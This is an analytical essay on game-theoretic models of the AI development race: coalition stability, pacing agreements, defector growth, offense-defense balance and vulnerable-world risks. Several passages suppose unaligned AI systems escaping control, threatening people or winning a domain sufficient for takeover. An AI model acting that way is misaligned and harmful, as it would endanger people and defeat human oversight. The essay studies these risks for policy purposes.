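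Cooperation is easier to sustain when there is less uncertainty. If the ten states know that the answer is between six and ten, a state that leaves raises the risk by 20 percentage points and its own expected loss by 4, so all ten can keep cooperating. With these numbers, cooperation becomes unstable once there are more than eight equally likely answers. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for such a dividing line in the laboratory and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Better science can therefore save an agreement without changing anyone's interests, if it narrows the range enough.

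### What carries over to AI

Barrett's small coalitions are less of a handicap in AI than in climate policy because only a few states and companies can build the most advanced AI systems, while nearly every country emits greenhouse gases. Two or three members could account for most of the danger, though any capable developer they left out could still cause a catastrophe by itself.

Restricting exports of advanced chips is the obvious trade penalty for an AI coalition, but the penalty has to outweigh what the defector expects to gain. Suppose one of the ten states could win a private prize worth 8 by breaking the rule. Deterring it would then take a penalty above 10.5, up from 2.5 without the prize, but the other nine can impose only 0.5 each, or 4.5 in total. Nordhaus's club had the same problem at a carbon price of $100 a tonne, and a leading developer would give up far more by halting work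 on superintelligence than a steelmaker does by paying a carbon price.

Shared access to safe AI services could plausibly play the role of the Montreal Protocol's fund. It could win over states that mainly want medicines or economic growth, but it would do less to win over a state that wants to be ahead of its rivals. Substitutes have the same limit. A chemical company could replace CFCs with other products and stay in business, and an AI company could likewise sell narrower systems, but no substitute offers the power that a racer hopes to get from superintelligence.

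A forbidden AI training run is also harder to detect than banned emissions, because it releases no distinctive gas that a foreign station could measure. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone treaty could also survive a breach that lasted for years, because the damage built up slowly.

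The threshold experiments point to a further problem for an AI agreement. Governments can write a precise limit on compute into a treaty, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a system that escapes control. A state just below the limit may reasonably think that exceeding it slightly adds very little risk, and its rivals may think the same. Research that showed more precisely where the danger begins would help hold a coalition together, even if it did not make the systems safer.

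## Mathematical models of the AI race

In Barrett's and Nordhaus's models of environmental treaties, countries save money by staying out, but they gain nothing extra by polluting before others do. Models of the AI race add a prize for the leader and a disaster that becomes more likely when developers hurry. Researchers can use these models to work out how dangerous the race must be before slowing down is in a developer's own interest.

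*Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, is an early model of the AI race. In the model, several teams each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. They give up more when competition is fiercer and when they know more about their rivals' progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that giving up a little more safety could put it in front.

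### When the prize is near

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who race in pairs and copy whoever does better. Safe developers pay a small cost each round and advance at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid that cost and advance faster. Developers earn a little income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster.

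If the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is 100 and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe developers finish together and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but because they finish in two thirds of the time, each share is worth 75. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, and its win is worth 150. The figures for unsafe developers don't account for the risk of disaster.

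| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | 0 |
| 75% | 50 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

When the risk is 20 per cent, developers do better if they are all unsafe than if they are all safe. At 50 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 75 per cent, it is a stag hunt, but a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe has an average payoff of 25 from being safe and 28 from being unsafe. In the simulation, 81 per cent of developers were unsafe when the risk was 75 per cent, and almost none were when it was 90 per cent. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, developers do better if they are all safe once the risk exceeds 33 per cent, but safety spreads only when the risk is above 78 per cent.

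Some of the simulated developers played a version of tit for tat, which didn't help when the prize was near, because an unsafe rival got ahead in the first round and copying it afterwards never closed the gap. When the prize was a million rounds away, the first-round loss hardly mattered, and unsafe developers made up at most a fifth of the population. In these long races, reciprocity was most useful when unsafe work was hard to detect. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that general AI is imminent could itself make developers less careful.

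A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models safe developers that can slow an unsafe rival, but only by slowing themselves by the same amount. If they can stop the rival completely, safety spreads wherever it is better for everyone, so the threshold falls from 78 to 33 per cent. However, the punishers have to give up all their own progress against that rival, which a company with investors might refuse to do. Punishment can also hold back useful work when the risk is low. Helping other safe developers go faster avoids this problem in several of the cases studied.

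In these models, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. This assumption fits a failed product better than a loss of control over AI, which could ruin the careful developer too.

### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 (0 is a pause and 1 is full speed) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. It represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. Disaster can strike at any time while either firm is above the threshold, and there is no risk otherwise. Pacing here means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed *g*.

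A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks at rate β for each unit its rival adds. The firm discounts future profits at rate *r*. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, with time in years. If both firms race, their profits grow by 0.5 − 0.3, or 20 per cent a year. If both pace, they advance half as fast and their profits grow by 10 per cent a year.

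A stream of profits that grows at rate *k* and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) times its current annual level. Pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5 times current annual profit. The risk of disaster from racing acts as an additional discount, so if that risk is λ a year, racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ) times current annual profit. This equals 5 when λ is 0.1, so both firms prefer joint pacing when the risk is above 10 per cent a year.

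In general, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth that the two firms get by racing together. If the risk rises as the firms move further above the threshold, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant annual risk that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising risk.

In the model, both firms would rather race even when the risk of disaster is 9 per cent a year, which amounts to a 59 per cent chance within ten years. The firms care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also took account of the harm to everyone else.

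### Why both firms may keep racing

Wanting to pace together isn't enough. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk, shown here for the same numbers.

| Effective annual risk | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| 10% to 25% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 25% | Pacing, but not a rule of always racing |

These results are for strategies that depend only on the firms' current position. The upper limit is (1 − *g*)α, which is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

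At a risk of 20 per cent a year, joint pacing is worth 5 and joint racing is worth 3.3. If both firms slow to half speed, each loses 25 percentage points of annual profit growth by developing more slowly but regains 15 because its rival has also slowed. The net loss of 10 points is well worth accepting to avoid a 20 per cent risk. A firm that slows alone loses the full 25 points.

If a firm is level with its rival, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the risk, because the rival crosses the threshold anyway. A firm with a lead can keep the risk at zero for a while by staying on the threshold, but it gives up 25 points of growth to avoid a 20 per cent risk. So each firm keeps racing as long as it expects the other to do so. If the risk is above 25 per cent, a leader on the threshold would slow down even if it knew that its rival would not, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

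In a pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead. It waits while the firm behind races to catch up, and then both move at the same speed. A leader that is well ahead therefore has less reason to agree than a firm that is level with its rival.

When the firms start pacing also matters. Suppose the two are level but already above the threshold, so they have to pause and run the risk until safety catches up. At a constant risk of 20 per cent a year, pausing for *T* years and then pacing is worth 2 + 3*e*^(−0.5*T*), which falls below 3.3, the value of racing, once *T* exceeds 1.6 years. So two firms that both wanted to pace at the outset will keep racing if they let capability get more than 1.6 years ahead of safety.

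Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because it narrows the gap between the pacing speed and full speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the first limit falls from 10 to 4 per cent and the second from 25 to 10 per cent. But if risk increases steadily with distance above the threshold, racing by both firms may still be an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

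When the risk is between the two limits, the firms can also pace under a rule that both will race forever if either breaks the agreement. The threat is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium. It works like the retaliation in Axelrod's tournaments, except that a firm that retaliates exposes itself to the same disaster.

### How hidden models weaken restraint

In the model described so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, companies use new AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to produce profits and risk, only after a delay of *L* years.

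A firm that breaks the agreement can then race for *L* years while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices, the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 20 per cent a year, cheating is worth 6.67 − 3.33*e*^(−0.15*L*). This is 3.3 if the rival notices at once, and it exceeds 5, the value of pacing, if the rival takes more than 4.6 years to notice. The table shows the results for other levels of risk.

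| Annual risk | Longest delay at which pacing is sustainable |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 4.6 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

A six-month delay raises the risk needed to sustain pacing from 10 to 11.5 per cent. With these numbers, secrecy breaks an agreement only if the case for pacing was already marginal, though the firms might disagree about whether it was. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that rivals learn about internal progress sooner. The pacing proposals of 2026 also include this measure.

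Information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can respond to what they learn, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. It does harm in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams choose only once and can use news about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Sharing information between companies is therefore more likely to help if each can still react to a breach.

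Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that cooperation would be much more fragile if the firms didn't.

### What losing costs and what catastrophe costs

The earlier disagreement over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt results from modellers' different assumptions about losing the race and about catastrophe.

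| Model | What the loser gets | How catastrophe strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | A benefit, usually smaller than the winner's | Both countries bear a fixed cost if either accelerates |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | A loss as large as the winner's gain | The winner may lose control of its system, which ruins both |
| Roussel and colleagues | Anything from nothing to as much as the winner | A state that races has a 15 per cent risk of ruining both |

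In the model by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. Its expected benefit then rises by 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives a country's payoff for two levels of harm from a catastrophe.

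| Cost of catastrophe | Both baseline | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is 10. It becomes a stag hunt when the cost exceeds 16, for example at 20.

Raising the payoff for second place also changes the game. If coming second were worth 60, accelerating alone would gain only 0.2 × 40, or 8, so a cost of 10 would be enough to make the game a stag hunt. A coalition that credibly promised to share the benefits of AI with whoever came second could therefore make restraint easier, much as Ammann and Drexler hope.

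*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues instead that the cost of losing has no effect on which game the race is. If both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and nobody loses, so a side tempted to break the agreement compares only the gain from winning with the risk of ruin. The essay responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a country could be left behind permanently, and Hunter Ash, who argues that nobody can retaliate once a rival's superintelligence is running. Ash concludes that deterrence requires a risk of catastrophe "well north of 50%", but 50% is the right threshold only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

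The two models differ here because they mean different things by restraint. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restrained countries still build the technology, but more carefully, and one of them still comes second. In the essay, restraint means that nobody builds it. Even if everyone complies, countries therefore still have reason to fear losing under an agreement to go slowly, but not under a complete halt.

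Ash's worry matters more than the essay allows, because the worse losing is, the more trust a halt requires. In the essay's opening section, winning is worth 1, catastrophe −9 and a halt 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. With these payoffs, if losing is worth −1, a side should pause when it is more than 44 per cent confident that its rival will pause. The threshold rises to 71 per cent if losing is worth −5, and to 80 per cent if losing is as bad as catastrophe. The game is still a stag hunt, but a government that is very afraid of losing needs much better verification before it will take part.

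The value of winning is also open to dispute. A reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might hope superintelligence would let them live far longer. If that leader valued winning at 9 instead of 1, the risk above which pausing is better than building alone would rise from 10 to 50 per cent.

### Pausing with a lead

Roussel and colleagues model a race in which a state with a lead can pause and still win. A mutual pause is easier to sustain in this model when the winner gains a smaller advantage. Moderate doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence also helps, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

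An example with invented chances of winning shows the value of a lead. Suppose two states can each race or pause, and winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −*C*. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the chance that it does is 15 per cent if the winner raced. The frontrunner has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause, and a 60 per cent chance if it pauses while the laggard races.

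If the laggard races, the frontrunner gets 0.765 − 0.15*C* by racing and 0.6 − 0.06*C* by pausing, so it pauses if *C* is above about 1.8. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard gets 0.34 − 0.06*C* by racing and 0.1 by pausing, so it races if *C* is below 4.

| Cost of catastrophe, if winning is worth 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | Both race |
| 1.8 to 4 | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
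| Above 4 | Both pause |

In the middle range, the frontrunner's pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 6 per cent, but raises the laggard's chance of coming first from 10 to 40 per cent. If a longer lead let the frontrunner win 80 per cent of the time even while pausing, the laggard would stop racing once *C* passed 2.3. A lead therefore protects a coalition against a defector, and can also make racing not worth the risk for the defector.

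Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. These statements and polls show growing concern, but some governments may be less concerned than others. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers, they treat whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

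In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country bears the same cost of catastrophe whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that expects its rival to accelerate can't avoid the cost by holding back, so it accelerates too. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium even if the cost of catastrophe is 1,000. The essay's main model has the same feature, because only the first superintelligence matters and it is equally dangerous no matter who builds it.

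In the discussion below *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author accepts that the result changes if the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe. Suppose each system independently has a 20 per cent chance of escaping control. If both sides build, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 36 per cent and each side's average payoff is −3.24. A side that pauses while its rival builds gets −2.6. In this example, each side should pause whatever its rival does, so a halt doesn't require trust.

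The incentive to keep racing depends on how quickly the first superintelligence determines the outcome. If it does so immediately, a second project adds little danger, and mutual fear can keep the race going. If several powerful systems coexist for years, as Ammann expects, each additional one adds another chance of disaster, so an actor that recognises the danger has a reason to stop even if others continue.

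### Repeating the choice

Developers can change their speed over time, so Abraham and colleagues let countries choose again in each round until one develops artificial general intelligence, and give them some income in the meantime. In the earlier case where catastrophe means a loss of 10, for example, each country might earn 2 a round if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 3.

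If each country had to keep its initial choice for the whole race, both would accelerate. But they can both hold back if a single breach makes both accelerate from the next round onwards. Under this rule, a country that cheats gains an advantage only if the technology arrives before its rival responds, and it will almost certainly suffer the catastrophe in the end. With these numbers, cooperation holds as long as the chance of the technology arriving in any one round is below about 60 per cent.

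A round here is the time it takes to notice a breach and respond. If that takes a month, cooperation could survive until very late in the race, but if it takes two years, the technology may well arrive first. This result is more hopeful than Han and colleagues' finding that reciprocity fails when the prize is near, because in this model the cheat can't escape the harm from a catastrophe.

Root's model also gives the United States and China the option of sabotage. He finds that repeated encounters, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first all make competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment. A longer race thus gives the players more chances to attack each other as well as to retaliate against a cheat.

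### Forty-three games with human players

People role-playing governments and companies have also struggled to slow a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game had four or more main actors, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI.

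Players found it hard to cooperate, and usually did so only after a government had nationalised its companies or partnered with them. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it internally. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

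The coalitions that did form usually followed national lines, with American companies joining the United States and Chinese companies joining China. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. This kind of defection makes a large lead less safe than it looks in the example above, but of the models in this section, only Root's includes it.

Players also regularly stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or algorithmic secrets. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and a coalition that relied on its lead could lose it to theft even if no rival worked faster. Disrupting the chip supply slowed development but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable.

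The facilitators came to regard an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. With such a guarantee, they became more willing to accept China "winning". The payoff tables are consistent with this, since a guarantee of survival makes losing less bad.

These recollections come from people who ran a game designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and its rules put the players in a race from the start. The last game predates the systems and incidents of 2025 and 2026. The games are better evidence of how an agreement can break down than of how often it would.

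### What two players cannot show

The models by Fudenberg and Koh, Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Root, as well as the one in the essay, all have two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that very few actors have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. Abraham and colleagues list additional players as future work. With two players, either both cooperate or there is no coalition, so these models cannot show what a majority could do about a third player that refuses to cooperate.

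A third firm makes retaliation harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, a firm that responds to a breach by racing harms only itself and the firm that cheated. With three firms, it would also harm the partner that kept its word, which is the same weakness that tit for tat has in groups.

Han and colleagues extended their model to larger groups. When the prize is near, unsafe behaviour spreads over a wider range of risk levels in larger groups, because they are more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The safe teams in the model cannot act together against the unsafe one.

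*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to achieve artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms, regulating their resources or giving them ways to make binding commitments can sometimes improve the outcome. A merger removes a competitor, which may be easier than keeping it in an agreement.

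Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions suggest when a coalition could ignore an outsider. Because the risk depends on the most capable firm, two firms gain no safety by pacing if a third races past the threshold. But if the third firm starts at or below the threshold and can't develop faster than *g*, it never gets above it. If *g* is 0.5, such an outsider is harmless at half of full speed, but at a speed of 0.6, one that starts half a unit below the threshold crosses it after five years. A coalition that restricts the outsider's compute would have to keep it below that speed or speed up its own safety research within those five years.

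## When a small defector can beat a larger coalition

A coalition that holds most of the world's compute, money and talent might expect to contain a reckless outsider. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) set out the reasoning for this in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He was writing about people who share the world with hostile AI systems, but the reasoning applies to any majority facing a minority.

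### Copying the minority

Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and unaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that nobody intended, control 1 per cent. We can think of the people as 99 equal groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems. If each group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI systems, each party should end up with about 1 per cent of the influence, and people as a whole with about 99 per cent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. By the same logic, a coalition with 90 per cent of resources can act like nine copies of a defector with 10 per cent, and should keep its share.

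The argument assumes that whatever strategy the minority uses, an equally large part of the majority can use an equivalent one. "Stealing" here means copying. If an unaligned system makes money by trading, an aligned one can make the same trades and pay the profits to its owners. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so Christiano focuses on "flexible" influence, which they can put to any use later.

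Some strategies favour the majority. An actor that works with others who share its values will find more partners if those values are common. In a reply summarising the essay, Rohin Shah adds that a majority can do better than copying, for example by coordinating to shut down the unaligned systems.

Christiano calls the assumption a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail, of which he considers alignment the most important. If every very capable AI system ends up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. So a coalition that halts work on superintelligence because nobody can align it can't copy a racer that continues, since its own system would be just as dangerous.

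Threats can be hard to copy too. In Shah's example, an unaligned system threatens to kill people. They may have no equivalent threat because the system is less fragile than they are. Rules can also favour one side. In a parliament with obscure procedures, one faction may have manoeuvres that no other can copy, so the rest need to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

Wei Dai doubts that people can copy a strategy they don't understand. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program may see that it is gaining better positions, but can't do the same without letting their own program choose every move. Christiano replies that people can ask their AI to acquire whatever resources the other systems find useful. That answers Dai's objection only if people are willing to delegate that much. A coalition whose members insist on approving each important decision would be slower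 than a defector that lets its AI decide.

Shah agrees that people would probably keep their 99 per cent if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves, but he is unsure how the world would get into that position. On the essay's page, 23 other readers estimated the probability that the assumption is good enough to act on. Their answers ranged from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28 per cent.

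### What caution costs the coalition

A coalition that limits AI development has agreed not to rush as the defector does. Suppose the coalition starts with 90 units of resources and the defector with 10. Because the coalition is cautious, it only doubles its resources each year, while the defector multiplies its own by 2.5.

| Year | Coalition | Defector | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
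| 3 | 720 | 156 | 82% |
| 5 | 2,880 | 977 | 75% |
| 10 | 92,160 | 95,367 | 49% |

The coalition is nine times as large at first, but that ratio shrinks by a fifth every year, so the defector catches up after just under ten years. The coalition can still be cautious for a while. If safety research makes fast growth safe after five years, the coalition can then match the defector's pace and keep the 75 per cent of the combined total it still has. If the coalition were less cautious and grew by a factor of 2.3 each year instead of doubling, the defector would need 26 years to catch up.

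Size may also help the coalition grow. A larger group can run more experiments and share each discovery among more members. Suppose each side's yearly growth factor rises by 0.08 for every 10 per cent of total resources it holds. The coalition's resources now grow by a factor of 2.72 in the first year and the defector's by a factor of 2.58, so the coalition's lead widens despite its caution.

The coalition can easily lose this advantage. If it starts with 80 per cent, it grows 2.64 times while the defector grows 2.66 times, so it begins to fall behind. It needs to start with about 81 per cent to keep pace. Its members also have to pool their work. If nine members each hold 10 per cent and keep their discoveries to themselves, they grow only 2.08 times a year, while the defector grows 2.58 times.

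### When attack is cheaper than defence

So far the two sides have only competed for growth. If the defector attacks, the result also depends on the offence-defence balance. If the coalition has 90 units of resources and the defector has 10, the coalition can use up to nine units for defence against each unit of attack. If defence takes more than that, the coalition fails at once, even though it is nine times as large.

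Below that limit, the coalition faces a deadline because the defector grows faster. The table uses the first example again, without the benefits of size, and assumes both sides can commit all their resources to the conflict.

| Defence needed to cancel one unit of attack | How long the coalition can protect itself |
|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 13 years |
| 1 unit | 10 years |
| 3 units | 5 years |
| 6 units | 22 months |
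| More than 9 units | Not at all |

The coalition can copy the defector's weapons and ruin it in return, but this doesn't protect the coalition's own cities and power stations. The threat of retaliation may deter a government that wants to survive, but it does little against an attacker that expects to escape retaliation or doesn't mind being destroyed.

### How the balance changes with spending

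A fixed ratio is a simplification. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, a fixed ratio implies that $6 million will overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the ratio need not stay the same as spending grows. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so covering the whole border makes the wall far more than twice as useful. In 1940, Germany exploited the Maginot Line's lack of cover along France's border with Belgium. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for that gap.

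Software has a similar pattern. Attackers look for zero days, flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds some of them at random, in numbers proportional to its effort. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and each unit of effort finds one. If an attacker and a defender each put in 50 units, the attacker finds 50 flaws. On average, the defender has missed half of those, so the attacker has 25 it can use. The table compares an equally matched attacker with one that puts in a ninth of the defender's effort, like the defector in the growth example.

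| Defender's effort | Usable flaws, equal attacker | Usable flaws, attacker with one ninth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 45 | 24.8 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because each side finds flaws that the other misses. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws remain for the attacker alone to find. AI tools that search for flaws effectively increase both sides' effort, so they could make software less secure for a time before making it much more secure. The defender benefits sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

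The defender eventually wins only if it finds old flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. In the model, a flaw is also closed as soon as the defender finds it, but a hospital or power company may take months to install the fix. During that time, a small attacker needs only one serious flaw to succeed.

Missile defence probably doesn't improve in the same way. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and every surviving missile hits the ship, then with nine interceptors for each missile, one missile in 512 gets through. An attack by 100 missiles lands 0.2 hits on average, but an attack by 10,000 lands about 20, even though the defender still has nine interceptors for each missile. To bring the average back to about 0.2, the defender would need about 16 for each missile.

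The ship would be safe if its interceptors could form an unbroken wall, but they would get in one another's way and might hit friendly forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones have a better chance, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. They think it is plausible, but far from certain, that the defenders would eventually succeed.

A defector can choose where to attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a hostile AI system that wins in one domain sufficient for a takeover can break the defences in all the others. If so, defence is a weakest-link good, because a failure in one such domain undoes success in the rest. A coalition with an independent 95 per cent chance of holding each of five such domains has only a 77 per cent chance of holding them all.

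The post recommends several layers of defence, so that one layer stops what another misses. Three independent layers that each stop 80 per cent of attacks together let through less than 1 per cent. But the layers have to fail for different reasons, because three security systems that rely on the same AI model might all miss the same attack. The post also points out that defenders must obey the law while attackers needn't, and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain.

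Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He argues that well-behaved AI systems could fail to stop dangerous ones, partly because people wouldn't trust them with the necessary powers. Unlike Ammann, he doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience would solve the problem. He instead considers forcibly preventing anyone from building artificial general intelligence, letting friendly systems act without human correction, or building defences on a massive scale.

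### When one actor is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies so destructive that a single failure would be disastrous for a coalition. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

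Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless certain present conditions change. States currently can't reliably stop small groups from carrying out secret plans, and no institution reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

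The harm each attack can do matters as much as how easy the attack is. If five moderately skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year, terrorism would be a much greater threat, but most cities might survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after one release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

If 1,000 groups could make such a pathogen and each had a one in 1,000 chance of releasing it in any year, the chance of at least one release would be 63 per cent a year. If a coalition won over 900 of these groups and could fully trust them, the risk would fall to 9.5 per cent a year. The chance of a release over ten years would still be 63 per cent, so the coalition would only have delayed the catastrophe.

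The result depends heavily on how many groups want to cause a catastrophe. If each group's chance is one in a million a year, all 1,000 together pose a risk of only about 1 per cent over a decade. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do increasing harm. He says he has yet to see a data series showing this for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He also warns that planning around extreme but very unlikely cases can produce bad policy. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

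Bostrom's remedy is at least as controversial as his hypothesis. He argues that general protection against easy mass destruction would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. A reader defending him in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that this claim is conditional on the appearance of a biological technology that lets a single malicious user kill billions. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. A coalition that controlled the supply of these machines could do this without watching everyone.

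In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković worries that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering under a totalitarian regime. The novel illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. With the earlier numbers, if policing cut the number of capable groups from 1,000 to 100 but made each ten times as likely to act, the annual risk would still be about 63 per cent. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies so that governments can identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them.

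A defector can also endanger everyone without wanting to. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent risk that would take another ten years to rule out. They might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. An AI developer that expects its rivals to continue faces the same temptation, so a coalition has to worry about ordinary ambition and fear as well as malice.

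### Could an actor that starts behind gain a decisive lead?

Having the best AI system doesn't give an actor a decisive strategic advantage if rivals can still resist or retaliate. To gain that advantage over a state with nuclear weapons, for example, the actor might need a way to find and disable that state's missile submarines. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use that monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union.

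AI that does AI research could produce much larger leads. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this AI would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. The compute used in the largest training runs has increased about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Improvements made after the main training run may add another factor of three. Once AI does as much research as people do, most of the growth in total research effort would come from AI.

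A century of progress in a decade means research at ten times its ordinary speed. This favours a coalition that is ahead if it uses the new systems, but it favours a defector if the coalition holds back. Suppose the coalition reaches the level needed for automated research six months before the defector. Once the defector reaches that level, it does research at ten times the ordinary speed.

| Coalition's research speed | Its lead when the defector speeds up, in ordinary progress | Time the defector then needs to catch up |
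|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| Five times ordinary | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| Ten times ordinary | 5 years | It never does |

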